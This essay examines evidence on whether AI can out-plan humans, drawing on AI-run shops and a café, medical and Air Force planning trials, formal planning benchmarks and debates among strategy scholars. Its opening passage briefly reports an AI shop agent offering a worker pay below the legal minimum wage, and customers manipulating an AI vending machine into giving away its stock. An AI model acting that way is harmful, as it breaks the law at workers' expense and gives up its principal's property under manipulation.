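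Some of the agents' plans were bad from the start. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead when someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Few shopkeepers would know this either, though a cautious one might have checked before signing an unusual contract. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

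People also delivered the shop's goods, stocked its shelves, checked purchases and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. Anthropic blames many of the problems on the models' training to be helpful, which led them to act more like friends than shopkeepers. When Wall Street Journal reporters were the customers, they manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

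Anthropic compared Claudius only with what it would expect of a human manager. No human ran the same shop with the same tools and mischievous customers. A person would almost certainly have handled the tungsten cubes better, but there is no human result to compare with the second phase's profits.

### A boutique in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, and had a $100,000 budget, a three-year lease and human staff to manage.

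The shop doesn't seem to be doing well. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* on 13 September 2026 that it was making a loss, although its employees were satisfied. The next day, a Slashdot headline about a visit by the news site SFGate described the shop as having no customers and nothing useful for sale, and as "losing money fast".

A lack of customers suggests a problem with the plan. If people don't want what a shop sells, it won't help much to schedule the staff better or pay suppliers on time. But some of the most important decisions were part of the set-up. A cautious planner with $100,000 might have started with a market stall to find out what people would buy, but Luna had a three-year lease from the beginning. If rent and wages came to $15,000 a month, the budget would last less than seven months without sales.

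The shop may also have a purpose other than profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear reason for the store to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. Yu (2026), in the Korean outlet AI Post, reports that the company opened a waiting list in November 2026 for owners who want its AI to run their businesses. A loss-making shop that attracts reporters from several countries could be a good investment for Andon Labs, but that would be little evidence of Luna's skill as a shopkeeper.

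Luna's handling of one employee, who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, is a clearer example of poor execution. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it, and acted on it only after a reminder. Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, and adds that agents have difficulty acting without a prompt. The lending company in EnterpriseArena failed for a similar reason, as GPT-5.4 did nothing month after month while the cash ran out.

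### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also rented a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge of it. The company told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly, and work out the details itself. Mona had $21,000 to spend, and human baristas made the coffee and served the customers.

Mona was good at setting up the business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. A new owner might easily get these jobs wrong, especially the permits.

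Mona did worse at the daily ordering. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once old orders no longer fit into the window, Mona had no information about them. If so, the set-up was partly at fault, because a list of past orders and current stock could have prevented these mistakes. Claudius made fewer such mistakes after Anthropic improved its records.

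Reports of the café's finances depend on when they appeared and what they counted. On 12 May 2026, about four weeks after the café opened, Landymore reported sales of $5,700 and said that Mona had spent more than $16,000 of the budget. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both could be right, because a new café can attract plenty of customers and still lose money while it pays for equipment and supplies. Andon Labs hoped that such one-off costs explained most of the early losses.

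Six months later, that hope had not come true. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. At $10 each, those purchases would bring in less than $100 a day, compared with roughly $200 in the first month. On many days, the charges for using the AI model equaled or exceeded the café's revenue, leaving nothing from sales to pay for wages or coffee beans.

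At ten cents each, the 3,000 rubber gloves would cost $300, less than 2% of what the café spent in its first month. The bigger problem was that the café had so few customers that it would lose money even with perfect ordering. It might need a different menu, better advertising or a busier street, though Andon Labs had already chosen the location.

Neither the shop nor the café has a human comparison. Many new cafés run by people lose money too, and a good manager might also have struggled at that address. Andon Labs could compare Mona with an experienced café manager by choosing at random which of them runs the café each month. The baristas and the address would stay the same, so differences in waste and profit would be easier to attribute to the managers. To see whether the planning or the execution was at fault, the human manager could carry out Mona's plan in some months and their own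 in others.

### Parties and weddings

Running a shop takes months and its success depends on strangers wanting to buy something, whereas an event has a fixed date, a budget, and guests who can say afterwards whether they enjoyed it. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used a child's party and a wedding with 100 guests as tests in her forecasts for 2026. In August 2026, it was still unclear whether AI could organise the party, and it was far from being able to organise the wedding.

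Wedding checklists are easy to find, so the hard part is mostly carrying one out. The organiser has to deal with a venue, a caterer, a photographer and 100 guests, some of whom answer late or change their minds. If the caterer goes to the wrong address, the couple can't hold the wedding again. Mistakes are easier to fix at a café, which can order more bread the next day, or at a child's party, where a parent can usually order pizza instead.

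If the wedding guests go hungry, we still need to know why. The plan may have allowed too little food, or the agent may have planned enough but forgotten to confirm the order. It may also have done everything else right but been unable to pay the deposit because nobody had given it a bank card.

Comparing AI with human planners should be easier for events than for businesses, because professionals regularly organise weddings and parents organise children's parties. Researchers could randomly assign families to an AI agent or a professional planner, with the same budget for similar parties. They should ask the families how the party went and count the hours the parents spent helping, because a party can go well even when the agent has left much of the work, such as making phone calls, to the parents.

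## Planning in medicine, the military and other expert fields

Doctors and military staff write plans every day, and both professions have written standards for a good plan. This makes it easier to compare AI with people in these fields than in a shop or a café. Ngo's claim also covers many domains, so it matters how well AI plans outside business.

### Plans for patients

A diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a patient, and a management plan covers what to do next, such as which tests to order and when to see the patient again. The right plan depends on the person as well as the disease. Suppose a scan of a hospital patient shows a 2 cm lump in one lung, which may well be cancer. A patient who is unlikely to come back might need a biopsy at once, while one with only a short time to live might be better off with occasional scans. This example comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement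 of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025).

In a randomised trial, 92 physicians had an hour to plan care in up to five cases based on real patients. Information arrived in stages, so the physicians had to keep revising their plans. Half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual resources, such as Google. Graders scored the answers using a marking scheme that experts had written.

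Physicians scored 35.7% on average without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the physicians who used it added nothing measurable to its score. Its lead over the unaided physicians could be due to chance (p = 0.074), partly because it made only 25 attempts. It also fell far short of beating every physician. A quarter of the unaided physicians' answers scored above 47.8%, although some of these may have been lucky or about easier cases.

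The marking scheme gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, which favours long answers. Goh and colleagues capped the points for each question to limit this problem, but when they adjusted for length, the benefit of having GPT-4 still fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scheme also didn't penalise planners for ordering unnecessary tests, which patients would have to undergo.

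Google tested a more specialised system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which uses its Gemini models to talk with patients and plan their care. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases from five specialties, including cardiology. Actors played the patients, and each had three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with a physician, reporting new symptoms and test results as the case went on. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

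| Share of plans that specialists rated favourably | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment precise enough, first visit | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, first visit | 89% | 75% |
| No inappropriate tests, second visit | 79% | 83% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. AMIE stayed ahead on precision and guidelines at all three visits, but there was no clear difference in overall appropriateness after the first visit. Some of its lead in precision may reflect how much detail the physicians wrote down, since a physician who writes "start a drug for blood pressure" may know which one she would prescribe.

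AMIE's other advantage was reading speed. AMIE and the physicians could use the same 627 clinical guidelines, many 30 to 50 pages long. AMIE could read about six and produce a plan within roughly a minute, which no physician can do while chatting with a patient. This speed would be useful in a real clinic too. But the researchers had built the cases and reference answers around the guidelines, so the test rewarded following them. The physicians were also generalists working on specialists' cases, so a cardiologist might have beaten AMIE in cardiology.

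AMIE had no such lead when it planned for real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that in a primary care clinic, AMIE's plans were about as safe and appropriate as the physicians', but needed improvement on practicality and cost. AMIE was at a disadvantage because the physicians knew more about the patients. However, Ngo's claim requires a comparison with humans working without AI, and these physicians had information from AMIE's conversation with the patient and its summary.

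None of these comparisons shows whether AI plans make patients healthier. The first two used written cases and actors, and a judgment that a plan is appropriate is still an opinion. A trial that measured patient outcomes would be much easier to run than one with new businesses, because clinics see so many patients. Telling an 80% recovery rate from 75% would take about 1,100 patients per group, by the same formula used for ventures. A large chain of clinics could recruit that many for a common illness, but it would first need to be confident that the AI's plans were safe.

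### Battle plans

Software could match officers at part of military planning before LLMs existed. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a program that turned a commander's rough idea for an attack into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. Nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staff for five brigade-sized attacks. To test whether the officers were biased against computers, the researchers made copies of the human plans look machine-made and added spelling mistakes to copies of CADET's.

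CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, where 5 meant typical army quality. CADET's took about 0.4 hours of human work and the staff's about 16. The grades varied so much that, with only 36 sets of them, the true gap could have been more than a point in either direction. CADET also needed a commander to supply the strategy and a retired officer to correct 2% to 3% of the entries. It did what Mintzberg called strategic programming, which means working out the consequences of a strategy that somebody else has chosen.

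The US Air Force gave software more to decide in recent experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), three of which took place in 2025. Companies built AI tools in about two weeks, and military personnel worked on the same kinds of problems with and without the tools. Breaking Defense reported that in the first experiment, people with the tools made decisions seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions.

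In the second, an AI and human staff chose weapons and aircraft for given targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the AI produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But some of the AI's options wouldn't have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general says the software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

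Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DefenseScoop that the software made errors about as often as people did (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, seven of ten plans would be usable, which is still more than the three the staff wrote. But someone has to find the three unusable ones. If an officer needs 90 seconds to check each plan, checking all ten takes 15 minutes, which uses up most of the time saved.

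In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools planned for problems that included an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. The AI tools took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes.

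These figures compare the best of several tools with ordinary personnel under difficult conditions. Ohlund described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had an hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted this material so that its software could use it. Experienced planners with a day to work might have done far better than 48%.

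The meaning of "viable" is also unclear. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, by what standard, or how many there were. The best clue is a forerunner from September 2024. Henley writes in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that members of the Air Force team behind the project assessed the software themselves, for speed, correctness, completeness and ease of use. Completeness meant considering every option that was physically possible and tactically sound. An invitation to companies for a DASH on the same task, reposted by BidNet Direct, lists the same four criteria. If the same team judged the 2025 plans, it was grading its own project and may have known which plans came from the AI.

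The simulation didn't fully include weather either, so people had to add its effects by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon. Henley also doesn't say how many of the tools used LLMs. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for real operations, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

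The Air Force has since moved on to problems that may be more like business decisions. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers the July 2026 experiment, Ohlund describes ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people have to weigh competing aims. The account gives no new figures comparing AI plans with human ones.

### Plans that a program can check

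Formal planning problems include the block-stacking puzzles of early AI research and tasks such as getting a package from Paris to London by truck. The planner knows the rules, the starting situation and the goal, so a program can check any plan. Early LLMs failed at these problems so often that many researchers concluded LLMs couldn't plan.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) showed how much has changed. The researchers wrote 360 new problems of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks to stack, and used them to compare LLMs with three specialized planning programs, two of which had won events at the most recent international planning competition.

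| Planner | Problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 |

Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, did about as well as the best program, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, overtook that program in 2026. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that the models couldn't use the meanings of words like "truck", Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems.

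Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu on four types of problem and lost on the other four. Using the best of the three programs for each type would solve 253 problems, more than Gemini solved, so beating the best single planner is not the same as beating the best specialists. The programs also need only one processor core, often for a few seconds, while an LLM needs far more computing power. They are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, but this test accepted any plan that worked.

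No people took part, so the results are not direct evidence for or against Ngo's claim. But several of the LLMs' valid plans had more than 200 steps, which rules out the old explanation that LLMs can't work through a long plan.

Some kinds of planning may be improving faster than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small and medium-sized open models on 1,040 questions about formal problems. The larger of these models, and those that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging whether a goal could be reached or which stages every successful plan must include. A restaurant planner with the same weakness might describe every step of the renovation correctly without noticing that the building can never get a licence. Nobody has shown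 that the largest models share this weakness.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) describes another approach, in which an LLM writes a description of the problem and a planning program searches for a plan. When the researchers asked an LLM for the plans directly, it failed on problems with more than 100 objects, leaving out necessary actions or refusing to write a plan. A company scheduling 150 deliveries might therefore do better with an LLM and a planning program than with an LLM alone.

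### Planning a trip

Travel planning is closer to business planning because a plan must meet many requirements at once, including some that the customer never mentions. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo met all the requirements on only 0.6% of the tasks in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips. Newer systems do much better, but their results depend on how they divide the work. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports that on TravelPlanner requests with at least five constraints, a simple agent still succeeded only 2.1% of the time, while a system of several cooperating agents succeeded 36.8%.

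*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on a harder benchmark with invented flights, hotels and attractions. A program checked each plan on up to nine points, such as whether the hotel existed, the total was within budget and the traveller could get from one place to the next in time. The best agent, based on GPT-5.6, produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the trips that were possible, while the median agent did so for 6.6%.

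Such all-or-nothing scoring is strict because small risks of failure add up, as in the ten-step plan for a food stall. But GPT-5.6 mostly failed on one check, which covered the traveller's unstated needs. For example, a request might mention a disabled traveller without listing the facilities that the hotel must have. GPT-5.6 passed this check only 46.3% of the time, and every other check at least 86.7% of the time.

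A human travel agent would normally ask about such things, but the benchmark gives the AI a single request. It also assigns the same needs to every traveller of a given type, although a real family might be happy with less. People checked that every solvable trip had a perfect answer, but Qi and colleagues don't report how often a travel agent would find one, so we can't tell whether a professional would score higher or lower than 46.2%.

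### Where AI has the lead

The table puts these results beside Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison in AI research.

| Field | Human comparator | Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care, written cases | 92 physicians, half of them unaided | Experts' marking scheme | GPT-4 43.7%, unaided physicians 35.7%; could be chance | 2023–24 |
| Patient care, actors | 21 primary care physicians | Specialists' blind ratings | AMIE ahead at first visit, 88% to 74%; no clear overall difference later | 2025 |
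| Patient care, real clinic | Primary care physicians with more information | Safety and appropriateness | Similar | 2026 |
| Army brigade attacks | Staffs of four or five officers | Officers' blind grades | CADET 4.2, staff 4.4 out of 10 | Published 2016 |
| Air Force courses of action | US, Canadian and British personnel | Viability; judges not named | Best tool 97%, people 48% | September 2025 |
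| Formal planning | None; planning programs instead | Valid plans for 360 problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro 245, best program 234 | 2026 |
| Travel | None; answers checked by people | All requirements met | GPT-5.6 46.2% | 2026 |
| AI research | Best of at least two experts per task | Efficient use of computing time | Opus 5.5 ahead by a factor of 2.3 | 2026 |

AI tends to outperform people when the planner can get all the important information in writing. AMIE had the guidelines, and the Air Force tools had 20 pages of briefing. AI does less well when important facts aren't written down, such as what a traveller needs or what is practical in a particular clinic. Agreed standards and quick checking also seem to help, because developers can use them to improve a system before the test, as the companies behind the Air Force tools did with feedback from the battle managers.

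But this pattern comes from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. The Air Force participants were also short of time, which may have mattered more than the written briefing. An advantage is also easier to detect when judges agree. The nine officers had such different tastes that their judgments might not have shown a difference even if CADET's plans were clearly better or worse than the staff's. A better test would keep the task the same and vary one condition, for instance by giving AMIE and the physicians the same cases with and without the patient's home circumstances.

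If the pattern is real, AI would probably be worse at planning a new business than its results in these fields suggest. A restaurant owner may not have written down why her regulars come, experts disagree about what she should do next, and she may need a year to find out who was right. In the Kickstarter forecasts, where AI did well, the projects had short written summaries and a clear result within weeks or months.

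A direct test of Ngo's claim would score the same AI and the same people in several unrelated fields, and none of these studies did that. Palepu and colleagues came closest, testing one AI and one group of physicians across five specialties. But all five were medical, and each physician handled only about five of the 100 cases, too few to identify the best physician. GDPval covered 44 occupations but used different professionals in each.

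Hardly anyone is good at planning in fields as far apart as medicine and air warfare, so a single AI that only matched ordinary professionals in each would probably have a higher average than almost any individual. But the leads in the table belong to different systems, some of them built for one task, so they don't show that one AI can do this. Planning skill probably carries over much better between McKinsey's clients, which makes the best human harder to beat there.

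## Arguments about whether AI can do strategy

Some scholars try to answer the question by asking what AI and strategy are, without waiting for better tests. In August 2025, a laboratory at the University of Utah and the journal *Strategy Science* held a conference on whether AI can do strategy, meaning choosing what a company will do to get ahead, such as which market to enter. Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) then gave their conflicting answers in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a set of seven short essays.

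Their question differs from Ngo's. If AI can't do strategy at all, it can hardly write better plans than any human could for companies that need a new strategy. But even if AI can do strategy, some people may still do it better.

### Can AI only repeat the past?

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, argues that AI cannot do strategy. His argument has three premises:

1. AI systems learn patterns from past data and can only repeat or recombine them.
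2. These patterns describe what usually works across many companies, while a strategy is for one company.
3. A good strategy needs a theory of what would cause a future unlike the past, and most people may reject that theory at first.

To support the claim that AI only repeats the past, Felin describes a thought experiment he developed with Matthias Holweg, in which an LLM in 1633 has been trained on every scientific text written up to then. If someone asked it about Galileo's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, Felin expects it would call the theory wrong, because most of those texts did.

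Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models on texts from before various cut-off dates, ranging from 1913 to 1946. According to Felin, these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and are no use for predicting the future. But his essay gives no scores for them, or for people of the time who tried to predict the same things. Most scholars in 1633 also rejected Galileo's theory, so an LLM that rejected it would be no worse than a typical expert. But it would be worse than Galileo, and Ngo's prediction covers every individual human. Galileo also had a telescope, so a fairer test would give the model his observations and ask which theory explained them better.

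Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter tournament, replies that people also learn only from past experience. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most new strategies combine existing ideas. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of other people's research and failures. Felin answers that there are far too many possible combinations to try them all, and nearly all are useless. He thinks people use a theory to choose which ones to try, whereas AI relies on which things have appeared together in the past.

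The point about individual companies is easier to answer. Suppose most cafés gain from opening earlier, but one is next to a theatre and gets most of its customers at night. An AI that knew only the general pattern would give this café bad advice. But an LLM can also read a description of the café, so its advice depends on whether it has the relevant details and uses them. The "trendslop" study suggests models sometimes give too much weight to what sounds good in general. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays came out, thinks lack of access is a problem too, because common AI tools have little information about a company's situation. Companies could fix part of this by giving the AI more of their records.

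Felin also cites a study by Gius, who found that disagreement among startup competition judges predicts a startup's success. An AI that averages many opinions could miss the startups that divide judges. But Gius's finding is a pattern across many companies, and AI is good at learning such patterns. A program could evaluate each idea many times and look for ideas that receive both very high and very low scores.

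Felin's best evidence on futures unlike the past is Bonelli's study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes, but invested more in companies that resembled past successes and missed more of the unusual ones that became huge. This can lower a fund's returns. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. If it picks familiar ones, 40 return $3 million each and the rest return nothing, for a total of $120 million. If it picks unusual ones, only ten return $3 million each, but two return $100 million each, for a total of $230 million. A bank lending to the same startups would prefer the familiar ones, because it gets back only its loan and interest however well they do.

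The investors' tools weren't necessarily LLMs, and a tool that ranks startups by their resemblance to past winners will favour familiar ones. The study is better evidence against choosing ventures that way than against AI in general.

Lakhani accepts that AI lacks true causal reasoning but thinks critics compare it with an ideal strategist who doesn't exist. He argues that real executives rarely use formal causal logic and that human experts make many mistakes. In one study he cites, experienced dentists who examined X-rays missed about 49% of the problems and reported problems in about 31% of healthy cases. This is a good reply if AI only has to beat typical professionals, but to beat every individual human, it would also have to beat the few who reason well about causes.

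### New answers to old mathematical problems

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can only repeat dominant beliefs, because it has famous questions that experts have failed to answer for decades. AI has answered several of them since Felin's essay appeared in March 2026.

One is the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. For 80 years, most experts believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found better ones, whose advantage keeps growing with the number of points. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this was the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in a top mathematics journal if people had written it unaided.

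In November, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which is used to find the best way to divide limited resources, such as how many loaves and cakes a baker should make with a certain amount of flour and oven time. The possible choices form a shape with flat sides, and a standard method walks along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is the claim that a fairly short walk always exists, even for shapes with many sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model proved this false. Experts had disagreed about the answer, so the model had no consensus to repeat. The other result is a new kind of efficient method for linear programming.

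*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

Felin wrote that an LLM "has no way whatsoever of going beyond" orthodox views. But an AI showed that the orthodox view of the unit distance problem was wrong, as it was in Galileo's case. Felin's first premise is therefore false if it means that AI can't make discoveries that contradict its training data.

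The premise might survive in a weaker form, because a new proof can combine old ideas. The mathematician Bloom examined another AI proof, in which the AI solved a 50-year-old problem in under an hour. The Decoder reports that Bloom traced the proof's core ideas at least as far back as a 1983 paper. Bloom suspects people had tried the obvious approach and given up when it failed, while the AI kept trying small variations until one worked. But if recombining old ideas can solve a problem experts couldn't solve for 50 years, it might also produce a good plan for a furniture company.

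The results are weaker evidence about whether AI can find the right question, because mathematicians had posed these problems long before and agreed on what would count as a solution. A furniture company with falling sales, by contrast, may not know whether its problem is the price, the designs or the delivery times. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do on the Hirsch conjecture or how much its researchers guided the work, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

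### Can searching make up for weaker judgement?

Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy, though not if a chief executive simply asks a chatbot what to do next. He imagines a larger system in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another argues against it, and others predict how competitors and customers would react. His case also has three premises:

1. Strategy means choosing actions now that will create more value later, so it depends on foresight.
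2. AI can generate and evaluate far more options than people can, which can make up for weaker judgement about each one.
3. AI improves at tasks that have a clear measure of success. Strategy lacks one, but researchers could create it.

Mari Sako of the University of Oxford objects that strategy starts with deciding what problem to solve. In an exam, someone else has already chosen the problem. Sako accepts that an AI could suggest problems as well as solutions, but thinks people must choose among them, because the choice depends on who they are. For example, one baker may want to open ten shops and another may want to be home by three o'clock. This limits what an AI can decide alone, but a human consultant also has to ask a baker what she wants.

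Csaszar models the claim about searching on chess, where programs combine a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through a huge number of moves. But a chess program is programmed with the rules and can calculate the exact position after each move. Nobody can calculate exactly how customers will respond to a new product, so the system has to rely on simulated customers, who may behave differently from real ones.

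A search is also limited by how well its results can be checked. Suppose each of an AI's attempts at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject all the wrong ones.

Suppose an AI writes 5,000 business plans, of which five are excellent, and a second AI judges them. The judge approves all five, but also 1% of the others, or about 50 plans. Only 5 of the 55 approved plans, or 9%, are excellent. Writing 50,000 plans wouldn't raise that share, because the judge would then approve about 50 excellent plans and 500 others. To raise it to 90%, the judge would have to approve only about one in 9,000 of the plans that aren't excellent.

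The search is still useful, since 9% is much better than the original 0.1%. The owner might be able to test the most promising plans until she finds a winner if they are for market stalls, but she can't do that with factories.

The main reason to doubt that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to strategy is that strategy is open-ended and its success is hard to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. AI did beat experts at choosing experiments in the same broad field in Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, but those tasks had quick feedback and easily checked results.

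The rejected papers are limited evidence about planning, because an agent could choose a good question and then run the experiments badly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models. The gap should matter less for decisions that a business can test quickly.

Csaszar hopes to narrow the gap by making strategy easier to measure. His suggestions include having AI predict how share prices will react to companies' announcements, and asking experts to compare AI plans with human ones. An AI that learned from these measures might get better at pleasing investors and experts without getting better at planning. Investors may welcome a merger that later fails, and in the Nigerian business plan competition, the judges' scores did not predict which businesses did well.

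Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University thinks past data may be good enough to teach AI about routine decisions, such as marketing campaigns. But she says it isn't clear what correct answers would look like for big decisions that depend on innovation. In practice, Csaszar would similarly use AI where feedback is quick and results can be checked, and keep people in charge where the stakes are high and feedback is poor. He disagrees with Felin mostly about whether the range of decisions suited to AI can change.

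### What if rivals get the same advice?

Jay Barney and other strategy scholars argue that AI can't give a company a lasting advantage. To have an advantage, a company must do something its rivals can't easily copy, but its rivals can use the same AI.

A plan that is profitable for one business can lose money if all its competitors follow it too. Suppose an AI advises a café to start serving breakfast. Setting up would cost $10,000, and breakfast customers in the town would bring in $60,000 a year after the cost of food and staff. If only one café follows the advice, it makes $50,000 in the first year. If two follow it and share the customers equally, each makes $20,000. If all ten cafés in town follow it and share the customers equally, each loses $4,000.

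This argument doesn't apply to every plan, because a plan can be worth following without giving anyone an advantage. If the AI instead shows all ten cafés how to waste less milk, each can save money, even if competition later forces them to pass some of the savings on to customers. A café that ignored the advice would be worse off than the others.

Csaszar and Lakhani both compare AI with the internet. By 1995, internet access was spreading widely, but a few companies, such as Amazon and Google, understood much better than others what they could do with it. Similarly, companies might gain an advantage by learning to use AI faster or by giving it data that their rivals don't have. This reply is reasonable, but Csaszar and Lakhani partly concede the point by making it, because the advantage would then come from the company's own skill or data.

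There is some evidence that AI can help individuals while making their work more alike. James Evans of the University of Chicago reports that scientists who adopt AI tools get more citations and reach senior positions sooner, but the range of questions they study shrinks as they move towards established subjects with plenty of data.

The argument applies to popular human consultants too, since they may give several competitors similar advice, but one AI could advise every café in the country on the same morning. To test Ngo's claim fairly, researchers should therefore judge each plan with the possibility in mind that competitors will receive it too. They could also tell the AI how many rivals are likely to ask the same question. A good planner might then suggest breakfast to two of the cafés and something else to the other eight.

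### Strategy as an argument between colleagues

Evans argues that good strategy comes from executives who notice different things and keep disagreeing about what they mean. A sales manager may hear that an important customer is unhappy while the finance director sees only that the customer still pays on time. AI products usually hide such disagreements by giving the user one polished recommendation, even though they may have generated several views internally. If people accept it without much thought, the company never has the argument that would have revealed the problem.

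In experiments by Evans and his colleagues, people who received a single credible-sounding recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did much better, though they felt less confident, when the AI openly argued for or against their original opinion. When they watched two AIs argue opposite sides, they did better and also had a more accurate sense of how much they knew. These experiments tested how well people judge information, not how well they choose a strategy, but managers have to judge a lot of information to choose a strategy.

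This objection is more about how companies present AI's advice than about what AI can do. A user can ask for the best case against a plan, and Csaszar's proposed system includes an agent to make that case. But two agents that have read the same files can't supply what a sales manager has just learned over lunch with a customer. Evans thinks people are still better at picking up this kind of information on the spot.

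Someone also has to get the plan adopted. Chatterji points out that a human strategist presents the analysis to other executives, persuades the chief executive and takes responsibility if the plan fails. He expects people to keep these jobs partly because colleagues will want to hold a person accountable. In the earlier formula, an AI plan might be worth more if adopted but be less likely to be adopted.

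However, Ngo compared AI with an individual, and a single outside consultant can't reproduce an argument between ten executives either. If Evans is right, the best strategies come from groups, so his argument supports human teams over AI more than it supports any one person over AI.

### Learning by months of tinkering

An expert may know things about a business that no one has written down. In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Steven Byrnes argued that people can gain such knowledge in a way that LLMs can't. He imagined giving someone a machine unlike anything on the internet. The person takes it apart, tightens or loosens pieces, and sees what changes. After weeks or months, they understand the machine so well that they can answer a new question about it in a second.

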